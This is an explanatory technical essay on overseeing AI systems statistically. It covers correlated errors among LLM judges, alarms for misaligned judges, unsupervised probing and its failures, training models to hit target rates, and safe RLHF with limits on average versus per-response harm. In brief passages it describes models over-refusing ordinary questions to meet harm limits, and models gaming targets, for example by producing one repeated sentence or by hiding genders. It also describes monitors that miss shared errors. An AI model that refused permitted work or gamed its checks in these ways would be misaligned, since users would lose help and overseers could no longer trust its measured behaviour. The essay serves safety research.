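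Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole panel fails. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 20% of claims, and each pair is wrong together on 10%. All three could be wrong together on 10% of claims, or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this in general and measured the gap with 67 models from 21 companies. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the official answers would also count as a failure by every model.

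Asking one model the same question many times is no substitute for a panel, because repetition averages out random errors but not systematic ones. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers to a question were the same, and in 48% of those cases the repeated answer was wrong.

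### Modelling the dependence

An overseer who knows which judges share errors can work around them. Fu and colleagues let the user specify which judges are dependent, then use only trios whose members are independent of one another. These dependencies are hard to identify because the company that made a judge is a poor guide to which other judges share its errors. The three most similar pairs on Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies.

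Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why diversity helps less than one might expect. If two judges accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Choosing more diverse judges reduces *ρ* but does nothing about *p*₁*p*₂, the overlap that remains when errors are independent. They tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, it rose slightly.

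In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the dependence from the scores themselves. They treat each score as a mixture of the response's true quality and hidden influences that affect several judges, such as a shared bias towards long answers. One version of the method sorts the judges into three groups that are independent once quality and the hidden influences are fixed, then solves for both using a more general form of the three-judge calculation. Across 12 benchmarks, the method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining scores.

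The calculation finds several hidden factors but doesn't show which of them is quality. By default, Zhao and colleagues choose the factor that explains the most shared variation among the judges. If a common misconception affects the scores more than quality does, this rule selects the misconception. For cases where the default is doubtful, they suggest using a small set of human ratings, which means relying on checked answers again.

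### Bounds and alarms

An overseer can also draw conclusions from the verdicts without assuming anything about how the judges' errors are related. When two judges disagree about whether a claim is true, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 17% of claims, their error rates must add up to at least 17%. On the other 83%, where they agree, both could be wrong every time. Knowing the judges' error rates would give a tighter limit. If the rates are 10% and 20%, both judges can be wrong on at most 10% of claims, however closely their errors are related. But the overseer needs checked answers to learn those rates.

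*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning as an alarm. The overseer sets a minimum accuracy, and a program searches for an answer key under which every judge could meet it. If no such key exists, at least one judge must be below the minimum.

The example uses 25 comparisons between two chatbots' responses, in which GPT-4 and a human panel each chose A, B or a tie. GPT-4 chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times, while the panel's counts were 4, 18 and 3. An overseer might require each grader to be right on more than 70% of the comparisons where A is correct, and likewise for B and for ties. If the panel meets this requirement, at most 5 of the correct answers can be A and at most 4 can be ties, because it chose A only 4 times and a tie only 3 times. At least 16 must then be B, but GPT-4 chose B only 10 times, so it could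 be right on at most 62.5% of them. At least one grader therefore fails the requirement, whatever the correct answers are.

Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm sounds at a required accuracy of 50%, and a follow-up, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), puts the threshold at 46%. The published counts do not support figures that low. If the correct answers were 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties, both graders could be right on at least two-thirds of each kind.

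The alarm produces no false positives when the calculation is correct, but it cannot identify the faulty judge. The follow-up compares such alarms to smoke alarms, which can't identify the cause of a problem or fix it. The alarm also never sounds when judges agree on a wrong answer.

### Consistency without labels

Logic can also link a judge's verdicts on different claims. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" cannot both be true, so a judge who accepts both has made a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs to find a minimum rate of shared error without checked answers. Suppose two judges review 100 pairs, each with one true and one false claim. On 10 pairs both judges accept the false claim, and on 6 of those they both accept the true one as well. The overseer can be certain of 6 shared errors. On the other 4 pairs, both judges accept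 the false claim and reject the true one, and the overseer cannot tell these verdicts from correct ones.

After the models' bias towards answering "yes" was removed, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the dataset. Gorbett and colleagues proved that it is impossible to tell from unlabelled verdicts how many consistent errors remain. Training judges to be consistent could therefore make the check less useful, because it removes contradictions without necessarily removing mistakes.

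Other researchers have used consistency to find the answers themselves. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe to read truth from a model's activations without any labels. For each question, the method feeds the model one version that ends in "yes" and another that ends in "no". The probe assigns them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and training minimises

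(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for opposite answers. The second penalises a probe for giving both versions 50%. The hope was that few features of a model's activations other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy both constraints. For example, a probe could give the "yes" version a probability of 1 and the "no" version 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, which is the best possible score, even though the probe detects only whether the number of letters is even, not whether an answer is true.

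The proof shows that such probes can exist but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes instead perfectly separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to reduce this problem by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, which removes some of the distracting features.

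Later methods did much better by adding a second source of information. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) search for a set of labels that is logically consistent and mutually predictable, meaning the model can predict each label from all the others. They then train the model on those labels. The table compares the accuracy of their method with that of contrast-consistent search and of training on existing labels.

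| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Wen and colleagues | Existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human ratings) |

Wen and colleagues also used their method to train a reward model, which scored responses while they trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Those evaluation scores came from another Claude model, so errors the two models share could have gone unnoticed.

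Logical consistency contributed less to these results than mutual predictability. It mainly ruled out trivial solutions, such as giving every case the same label. The rest of the information came from what the model had learned in pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains the success by treating the pretrained model as a prior that favours some sets of labels over others before anyone supplies an answer.

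The method therefore works only for concepts that already stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. No one told the model about this preference, and the method did no better than guessing.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested similar techniques under less favourable conditions. Some used no labels, while others learned from easy cases with known answers and were then applied to harder ones. When a prompt asked whether political statements were true, most techniques sorted them by political leaning instead. Other tests mixed maths problems with value judgments that have no correct answer, or trained a detector of malicious computer commands on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. No technique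 did reliably well on any of these challenges, and combining techniques only partly helped. The tests with mostly safe examples are closest to an overseer's usual position, because an overseer looking for rare failures has few to learn from and does not know which cases they are.

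## Can a language model be trained to hit a target rate?

When the goal is itself a rate, an overseer doesn't need to find out which outputs are wrong. If a publisher wants half of a model's biographies to be about women, the overseer only has to recognise which biographies are about women and change how often the model writes them.

Khalifa and colleagues developed a method for training a model to hit such targets, called generation with distributional control. They started by training GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies the model then wrote were about women, compared with about 18.6% of those on English Wikipedia.

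### Why a reward for each output cannot ask for half

Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average reward. Suppose a biography of a woman scores *r*, any other biography scores *s*, and the share about women is *q*. The average score is *qr* + (1 − *q*)*s*, which is a straight line in *q*, so it is highest at 100% women if *r* is larger and at 0% if *s* is larger. If the scores are equal, every share has the same average, and the reward does not favour 50% over 7.4%. No choice of scores makes 50% the single best share. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a basic limit of rewards calculated one text at a time.

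Adding the usual KL penalty, with strength *β*, makes the trained model an exponential tilt of the original, so rates between the two extremes become possible. If each biography of a woman gets a reward of 1 and every other biography gets 0, a *β* of about 0.40 raises the share of biographies about women from 7.4% to 50%. But neither the reward nor *β* sets 50% as the target, and the same settings would take a model that started at 18.6% to about 74%.

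### From a target to a weight

Distributional control starts with a feature function for each property and a target for the function's average. For example, the function can be a simple rule that classifies whether a biography is about a woman by the share of its pronouns that are female, with a target average of 0.5.

Many output distributions meet that target, including one that picks at random between one fixed biography of a woman and one of a man. To preserve as much of the original model's fluency and variety as possible, Khalifa and colleagues choose the distribution with the lowest KL divergence from the original, which is an exponential tilt of the original (see "How are known averages built into training?"). Any other distribution that meets the target has a higher KL divergence from the original. The difference equals that distribution's KL divergence from the tilted one, which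 is always above zero.

With one target, the weight *λ* takes a line of arithmetic. The odds that a biography is of a woman start at 7.4 to 92.6, or about 0.08, and at 50% they are 1. Tilting must therefore multiply the odds by 92.6/7.4, which is about 12.5, so

*λ* = ln 12.5 ≈ 2.53.

With several targets, changing one weight shifts the other averages, so the method has to find all the weights together. It uses importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution from samples of another. Khalifa and colleagues drew 20,000 texts from the original model. For any trial set of weights, each text counts in proportion to e raised to the sum of its weighted features. The weighted average of a feature then estimates how common that feature would be in the tilted distribution. A program adjusts the weights until these averages approach their targets, reusing the same texts each time.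 In the single-target case, about 1,480 of the 20,000 biographies would be of women, and counting each of those 12.5 times gives them about the same total weight as the other 18,520.

### From the weight to a trained model

The tilted distribution is a formula for the relative probability of any two finished biographies. It doesn't provide a way to write one, because a language model has to choose each token before the rest of the text exists. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a second copy of the model to imitate the tilted distribution.

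The training program samples a text and updates the copy to make it more likely to produce that text. The size of the update is proportional to the text's tilted score divided by the probability of sampling it. At first the samples come from the original model, so a biography of a woman counts 12.5 times as much as any other biography. Once the copy is closer to the tilted distribution than the current source of samples is, the program samples from the copy instead. Biographies of women are then more common in the samples, so each one counts for less. If the copy ever matched the tilted distribution, every text would count equally and the updates would cancel out on average.

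Training a model to imitate a distribution is different from training it to produce the distribution's most probable text. In a separate test, Khalifa and colleagues required every text to be very positive and trained a model to maximise the tilted score as a reward. All 10,000 samples from the resulting model met the requirement, but they were all the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism.

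### What the trained models reached

The exact solution has 50% women, while the trained model reached 36.7%. The table shows this result and the results of two harder tests. In one, Khalifa and colleagues set targets for four professions at once. In the other, they set a target rate for women and also required every biography to belong to one profession.

| Test | Property | Target | Before | After |
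|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four rates | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Art | 40% | about 10% | 31.6% |
| | Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Mixed, sports | Women / sports | 50% / 100% | 7.4% / 17.5% | 31.9% / 92.9% |
| Mixed, science | Women / science | 50% / 100% | 7.4% / 1.2% | 28.8% / 74.7% |

The mixed tests for art and business scored between these two on the profession requirement, at 88.6% and 82.4%, with about 37% women in each.

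Every rate moved toward its target, and the largest shortfalls were for the properties that were rarest before training. Part of the gap may have arisen before training. The program stopped adjusting the weights once the squared error, summed over the targets, fell below 0.01. With a single target, that allows an error of almost 10 percentage points, so a search that started at 7.4% women could have stopped at about 40%. The copy would then have been imitating a distribution with 40% women, and reaching 36.7% would be fairly accurate. The stopping rule can't explain the result for science, because it required an estimated science share of at least 30% and the trained model reached only 20.1%.

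Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether the difficulty lay in the model itself. They sampled a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and trained GPT-2 on most of them in the ordinary way. The version that best predicted unseen examples used the word in only 56% of its texts, even though every training example contained it. Further training raised the share, but by then the model was memorising its examples. This helps to explain why the mixed tests stopped short of 100%, but it is weaker evidence about a target of one half.

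The rates also depend on how the program recognises each property. A biography counted as science if it contained a word from a list that included "philosopher", "historian" and "student". Khalifa and colleagues published a sample from the model trained to write only about science, and more than half of its biographies were of philosophers. A model could therefore meet its target without writing more about chemists, even if that was what a publisher wanted.

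### Later methods

Training on weighted samples is noisy, because a few texts can carry most of the weight. Korbak and colleagues reduced the noise by subtracting the average weight, a standard reinforcement learning technique called a baseline. Texts with below-average weight then become less likely instead of slightly more likely. Their models met targets for topic, sentiment and gender more closely and with fewer samples. In *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak extended the approach to models that respond to a prompt, such as a document to summarise. He also showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train AI assistants, is a special case of matching a distribution.

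*Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) presents two successor methods. One estimates the weights from samples, as Khalifa and colleagues do, then turns them into a reward and trains the model with a KL penalty. A reward can therefore produce a target rate, provided someone first calculates the right reward for that particular model.

Their other method scores a whole batch of outputs without using the weights. The score is the squared difference between the batch average and the target, plus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Even a model that is exactly on target will miss it by chance in most batches, so the method subtracts an estimate of that chance error. In simulations, this method removed most of the error for up to 1,000 targets at once. The reward method usually failed beyond 30 targets, because no weighting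 of the sampled outputs could meet all of them together.

An overseer may care most about rates that are already low. Smith and colleagues simulated this case by trying to halve the probability of a rare outcome, using batches of 100 samples. Both methods removed 80–90% of the error when the probability started at 1%, and about half when it started at 0.1%. They did worse at lower starting probabilities because most batches contained no example of the outcome to learn from.

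### Target rates in image generators

Researchers have set similar targets for image generators, mostly to balance the gender and race of the people shown. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) steers the generator with added instructions while it is in use, and can produce any chosen proportions. *PopAlign* (2024) criticises such fixes for relying on a lookup table of known biases, and instead changes the model before release.

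*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) also changes the model, by converting the target rate into a label for each image. For every face in a batch, the method calculates how likely that face would be to belong to each group if the batch matched the target. It then trains the generator towards those labels, with a second penalty for altering the rest of the picture. The labels serve only to bring the total to the target, not to correct errors in particular images. This is acceptable because the overseer doesn't mind which portraits change.

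Smith and colleagues tested their batch method on an image generator for animal faces. When prompted for wildlife, the generator produced lions in 36% of images and foxes or wolves in less than 7%. They set a target of equal shares for six animals and measured the total variation distance, which is the share of images that would have to change species to meet the target. Training reduced the distance from 0.306 to 0.101.

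That improvement had drawbacks. About 8% of the new images showed none of the six animals, often showing a cat or a dog instead, and others blended two species. Some animals' rates also moved further from their target of 17% each while the total improved. Tigers fell from about 13% to 9% and cheetahs from 18% to 11%.

### Can a model produce a rate on request?

This training would be unnecessary if a model could follow an instruction such as "make half of these biographies about women". Zhao and colleagues, who found the bias in quiz answer positions, gave 11 models the simpler task of drawing numbers from 15 standard probability distributions without calling a random-number generator. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded.

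When models produced 1,000 numbers in one response, the best model passed a statistical test on 40% of the distributions and the median model passed on 7%. When they produced each number in a separate call, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution, and the other passed only on a weighted coin with a 70% chance of one outcome. On that coin, eight models missed the requested rate by at least 27 percentage points in separate calls, while no model missed it by more than 16 points in a single response. A model can compensate for earlier answers it can see, but in separate calls its probabilities have to be right every time.

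The errors were as large in ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues had six models each write 1,000 descriptions of a person for an image generator, in separate calls, and stated the US census shares in the prompt. The target for men was 49.5%, but GPT-4o made 75% of the people male and Llama 4 Scout made 97% female. GPT-4o also described no Hispanic people, against a target of 20%. Every model's average height was within 4 cm of the requested 169 cm, but the standard deviation was at most 5.6 cm instead of 10 cm, an error that an overseer who checked only the average would have missed.

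The usual remedy is to take the random choice away from the model. A program can toss a fair coin before each request and ask for a biography of a woman or a man depending on the result. Each prompt then specifies which one to write, and models follow such instructions much more reliably than a target rate. This works only if the overseer controls the prompts and a prompt can specify the property. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) leaves more of the choice to the model. A program proposes the result of a coin toss and the model decides whether to accept it, which reduces the bias but does not guarantee the rate.

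### Matching the spread of human answers

When researchers use language models to simulate opinion surveys, each question has its own target, the share of people who chose each answer. Models can often state these shares more accurately than they can reproduce them in simulated answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a "knowledge-to-simulation gap".

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) measured the gap with questions from the World Values Survey. Three open-weight models were told to answer as a typical member of each of 66 countries and regions, and were also asked to estimate the percentage of that population who would give each answer. The probabilities of the models' answers were then compared with those estimates. The two disagreed about the most likely answer on 37% of questions. The models' answers were also far too concentrated. Entropy,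 which is higher when answers are more evenly spread, averaged 0.77 for people, 0.83 to 0.87 for the models' estimates, and 0.17 to 0.51 for their answers.

A close match to the stated percentages can also mislead. One model's percentages matched opinion in Mongolia better than in all but one of the other countries and regions, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia is almost evenly divided on these questions, so a model that spreads its percentages widely will match it well without knowing anything about the country. Liu and colleagues propose a weighted mixture of the two distributions, which keeps the model's most likely answer 95.6% of the time and stays fairly close to human opinion. The mixture describes the model better but doesn't change its answers.

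Training can bring a model's answers closer to a target distribution. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on the share of people who gave each answer to about 1,050 survey questions. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced its average distance from the human answers from 0.22 to 0.13. Raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes unlikely answers more common, reduced the distance only to 0.17. Temperature flattens a distribution but keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't stop a model from favouring an answer that few people give.

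Open-ended questions were harder. Jo also trained the model on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks questions such as what people read besides books. The total variation distance on unseen questions fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67. For a fifth of those questions, the trained model still produced no answer that any respondent had given. The model also lost some of its ability to write creatively, which the survey scores would not have shown.

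Training on every question also requires a lot of survey data. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) trains a model to learn how answers shift between groups of people, instead of only matching the distribution of answers within each group. This reduces the data needed from real respondents by up to 69%.

### Does the rate hold for each prompt?

A model can meet a target rate over all prompts while missing it badly on each one. Suppose half of a model's stories are about nurses, 90% of them women, and half are about engineers, 10% of them women. A method that targets only an overall rate of 50% women would change nothing, because the stories already meet it.

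When an overall target forces a change, tilting still leaves the groups unequal, because it multiplies the odds in each by the same factor. The factor of 12.5 from the biographies would take a profession with 2% women to about 20%, and one with 20% women to about 76%. This happens at the mathematical optimum, so better training would not prevent it. Khalifa and colleagues reported the share of women for each of four professions, but each figure came from a separate model trained for that profession.

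The overseer can set a target for each prompt instead. Smith and colleagues did this with Google's Gemma 2 9B, having it write children's stories beginning "Once upon a time there was a lawyer", or a doctor, a teacher and so on. Only 18% of the lawyers were women. Telling the model to choose men and women with roughly equal probability reduced the imbalance, but it remained large. They then trained a single model on eight professions, sampling 64 stories for each in every batch. They calculated a separate penalty for each profession and added the penalties up, so strong, opposite biases in two professions could no longer cancel out.

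The batch method left less than a third as much imbalance as Khalifa and colleagues' method, but it moved the model further from the original. Each story scored 1 for a woman, −1 for a man and 0 if the program couldn't identify a gender, and the target average was 0. A model could meet that target by never revealing anyone's gender, so Smith and colleagues measured the final imbalance only among stories where the program could identify one.

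Someone also has to choose the right rate for each prompt. Smith and colleagues aimed for equal numbers, but 41% of US lawyers were women in 2024, so a publisher who wanted realistic stories would set a different target. For some prompts an even mix is wrong, as Google found when its Gemini image generator drew Nazi German soldiers as racially diverse.

No one can set a target for every prompt in advance, so the usefulness of this training depends largely on whether it carries over to new prompts. Smith and colleagues tested six professions left out of training. Four became significantly more balanced and two less balanced. Jo found that carry-over between survey topics depended on how closely related the topics were (politics and trust in institutions, for example, are closely related).

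## What happens when training limits only average harm?

A developer who limits average harm usually wants every response to be harmless, but uses the average because it is easier to train with. This differs from a target such as making half of all biographies about women, which is a goal for the responses as a group.

### Safe RLHF

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two responses is better overall, so they have to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single judgment. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two. Crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

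A reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model was trained on the harmlessness rankings and the safety marks. The cost model's score should be positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one. For example, a refusal to tell a user how to become a serial killer should get a low reward but a negative cost.

Dai and colleagues wanted the highest average reward with a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this limit for every possible response. An average cost is easier to handle because it has the same form as the average reward that training already maximises, so they limited the average cost instead and called the new goal a surrogate.

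Training then maximises

average reward − *λ* × average cost.

The multiplier *λ* rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. Dai and colleagues compared this method with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other, and even moderate weights did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

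After three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, an early open-weight model, the share of its responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model also became more helpful. The limit on average harm doesn't explain all of the improvement, because from the second round researchers also attacked the model and trained it on the prompts that had exposed weaknesses. Still, the result shows that harmful responses can become much rarer under a limit on average harm.

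### Safety compensation

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) illustrate a weakness of this approach with two prompts. A model's response to one has a harm score of −10, and its response to the other has a score of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. They call this safety compensation, because the very safe response makes up for the unsafe one.

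A low limit on average harm can therefore still allow many unsafe responses. Suppose harm scores can go no lower than −10 and every unsafe response scores 5. With a limit of zero, up to two-thirds of responses can be unsafe, since two scores of 5 cancel one of −10. Lowering the limit to −5 still allows up to a third. Only a limit of −10 rules out all unsafe responses, but it also requires every response to get the lowest possible score, and a model might achieve that only by refusing ordinary questions.

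The average harm also depends on which prompts are in the training set. If a developer adds harmless prompts, the average falls even though the model responds to each dangerous prompt as it did before.

Once the model's average harm score meets the limit, training no longer pushes it lower. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of limit while a model generates responses, without retraining it. The paper shows that when the limit forces any change, the ideal solution has an average harm score exactly equal to the limit. The multiplier *λ* then gives harm the same weight on every prompt. The ideal model reweights the reference model's probability of each response in proportion to e^((reward − *λ* × harm score)/*β*), where *β* is the strength of the KL penalty.

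Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous request has a reward of 6 and a cost of 5, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −10. If *λ* is 0.2, the detailed answer scores 6 − 1 = 5 and the refusal scores 1 + 2 = 3. If *β* is 1, tilting multiplies the odds of the detailed answer relative to the refusal by about 7.4. The refusal scores higher only when *λ* is above one-third, and *λ* need not rise that far if low costs on other prompts keep the average within the limit.

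### Rectifying each cost before averaging

Peng and colleagues prevent compensation by rectifying each cost *C*, which means replacing it with max(*C*, 0) so that negative costs become zero before the average is taken. The two costs in their example become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the model now breaks the limit of zero.

The method works because an average of numbers that are never negative can be zero only if all of them are zero. More generally, an aggregate constraint applies to every individual case when it requires the average to take its most extreme possible value. The limit of −10 in the earlier example had the same effect, but it required far more harmlessness than necessary. Rectifying moves the extreme value to the boundary between safe and unsafe, so making a response safer than that does not lower the average.

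A limit above zero on the rectified average still allows some harmful responses. If the rectified average is 0.1, up to 2% of responses can have a harm score of 5, or up to 0.2% can have a score of 50. An overseer who sees only the average cannot tell these cases apart. The rectified average still gives much stronger assurance than an ordinary average, because very safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones.

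In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) make a related assumption for agents that act over many steps: the harm counted at each step is never negative. An agent that finishes within its limit on total harm must then have stayed within it at every step. If harm could be negative, an agent could exceed the limit partway through and offset the excess later. Wachi and colleagues also note that requiring safety with certainty, instead of on average, usually lowers the reward an agent can obtain.

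In practice, Peng and colleagues sort each training batch by the sign of the cost. Training optimises only helpfulness for safe responses, but weighs helpfulness against cost for unsafe ones. Their *λ* grows with the rectified average and never falls, although they cap it to keep training under control. In the example of the dangerous request, the refusal's cost of −10 no longer raises its score, so the refusal scores higher only once *λ* exceeds 1. But *λ* keeps rising towards the cap as long as the model produces unsafe responses, regardless of how it responds to other prompts.

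The table compares their method with Safe RLHF. The cost model supplied by Dai and colleagues scored all the responses.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 58.4% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% |
| | Rectified | −12.43 | 8.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 56.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% |
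| | Rectified | −13.85 | 3.9% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost well below the limit of zero, yet almost a quarter of its responses were unsafe according to the cost model used to calculate that average. Rectifying reduced that share to under 9%, and the model was slightly more helpful than before safety training.

However, the rectified model also had a much lower average cost, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rectifying. The rectified Llama model and the Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF had almost the same average cost and similar shares of unsafe responses (8.5% and 9.4%). This is weak evidence because the two started from different models, but part of the improvement may come from the lower average cost.

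Peng and colleagues tested compensation more directly in another experiment. They started with a model whose average harm was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average did not make the model safer, but training with the rectified limit reduced the number of unsafe responses.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) also uses a rectified penalty, but averages the costs before applying it. In the two-prompt example, the penalty is max(−2.5, 0) = 0, so the unsafe response goes unpunished. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety only on average, and argue that a limit on every response would make training brittle. They prove that a large enough fixed penalty keeps the average cost from exceeding its limit by more than a chosen amount.

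Hounie and colleagues instead give each training example its own limit and multiplier. In their safety task, the probability of refusal must be high enough for each unsafe prompt and low enough for each safe one. If the model keeps answering one unsafe prompt, the multiplier for that prompt rises, however well the model behaves on other prompts.

It may be impossible to meet all of these limits at once, so Hounie and colleagues let the training program relax them, with a penalty that grows with the square of each relaxation. One violation of 4 therefore adds the same penalty as 16 violations of 1. In tests on small language models, the method reduced the worst violations while largely preserving performance. It requires someone to label the training prompts as safe or unsafe.

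### More confidence in the same average

A model's measured average harm may also differ from its true average by chance. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* by holding back some prompts for a final safety test. They use the model's responses to those prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on its average harm. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model. If a developer sets the allowed failure rate at 10%, the method should return a model whose true average is above the limit at most 10% of the time.

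In 30 trials with that setting, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. Chittepu and colleagues also trained one model with each method at each of five limits from 0 down to −12. Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest limits, while their method met all five. The guarantee depends on users sending the same mix of prompts as in the test, so it could fail if dangerous requests became more common.

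Even when that assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average. Suppose a model gives 1,000 test responses, half with a harm score of −10 and half with a score of 5. The average is −2.5, and the 90% upper bound is about −2.2, so the model comfortably passes a limit of zero even though half of its responses are unsafe. Testing more prompts would only make that result more certain.

The models that Chittepu and colleagues trained did much better than this. The cost model classified 97% to 99% of their responses as safe. Their training limit also includes a multiple of the standard deviation of the costs, which may have helped because it discourages a mixture of very safe and very unsafe responses.

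### Limits on the worst responses

Developers can also limit the average cost of only the worst cases, such as the worst 10%, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a cost budget of 25 per episode, where an episode is one attempt at a task. If 90 of 100 episodes have a cost of 0 and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each, the average is 10, well within budget, but the average for the worst 10% is 100, four times the budget.

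Simulated robots trained with standard methods had to navigate around hazards. In the worst 10% of episodes, their average harm was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these agents also exceeded the limit across all episodes, so an overseer could have spotted the problem from the overall average. The clearest exception had an average harm score of 19 overall but 139 in its worst episodes, and it also performed poorly at the task.

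As Tetteh and Fleming tightened the limits in the navigation tasks with dense hazards, the robots achieved almost nothing, yet the tail average stayed above about 130. In tasks that involved running within a speed limit, several methods made the tail safe without ruining performance. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail limit works when an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. A language model can usually respond safely by refusing, so it should meet a tail limit more easily, but it may become less helpful.

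*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language models. It starts from stochastic dominance, which requires the new model's cost to be no higher than the reference model's at every percentile. A lower cost at one percentile therefore cannot offset a higher cost at another.

Their training method, RAD, has a looser requirement. The average improvement across percentiles must reach a target, which they set at 10, with any worsening counted as zero. Suppose half of the reference model's responses have a harm score of −2 and half have a score of 2, while half of the new model's score −30 and half score 5. The improvement is 28 for half of the percentiles and counts as zero for the other half. The average is 14, so the new model meets the target even though its worst half is more harmful than before. The guarantee of lower risk holds only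 if there is no such worsening. Chittepu and colleagues report that the worsening typically approaches zero by the end of training.

RAD can also give more weight to the highest-cost percentiles. The version weighted like CVaR produced safe responses 97% of the time, compared with 92% for the version that weighted all percentiles equally, 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the model before safety training. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, so a lower average cannot explain its smaller share of unsafe responses. This is clearer evidence than the comparison in Peng and colleagues' table that the shape of the cost distribution matters.

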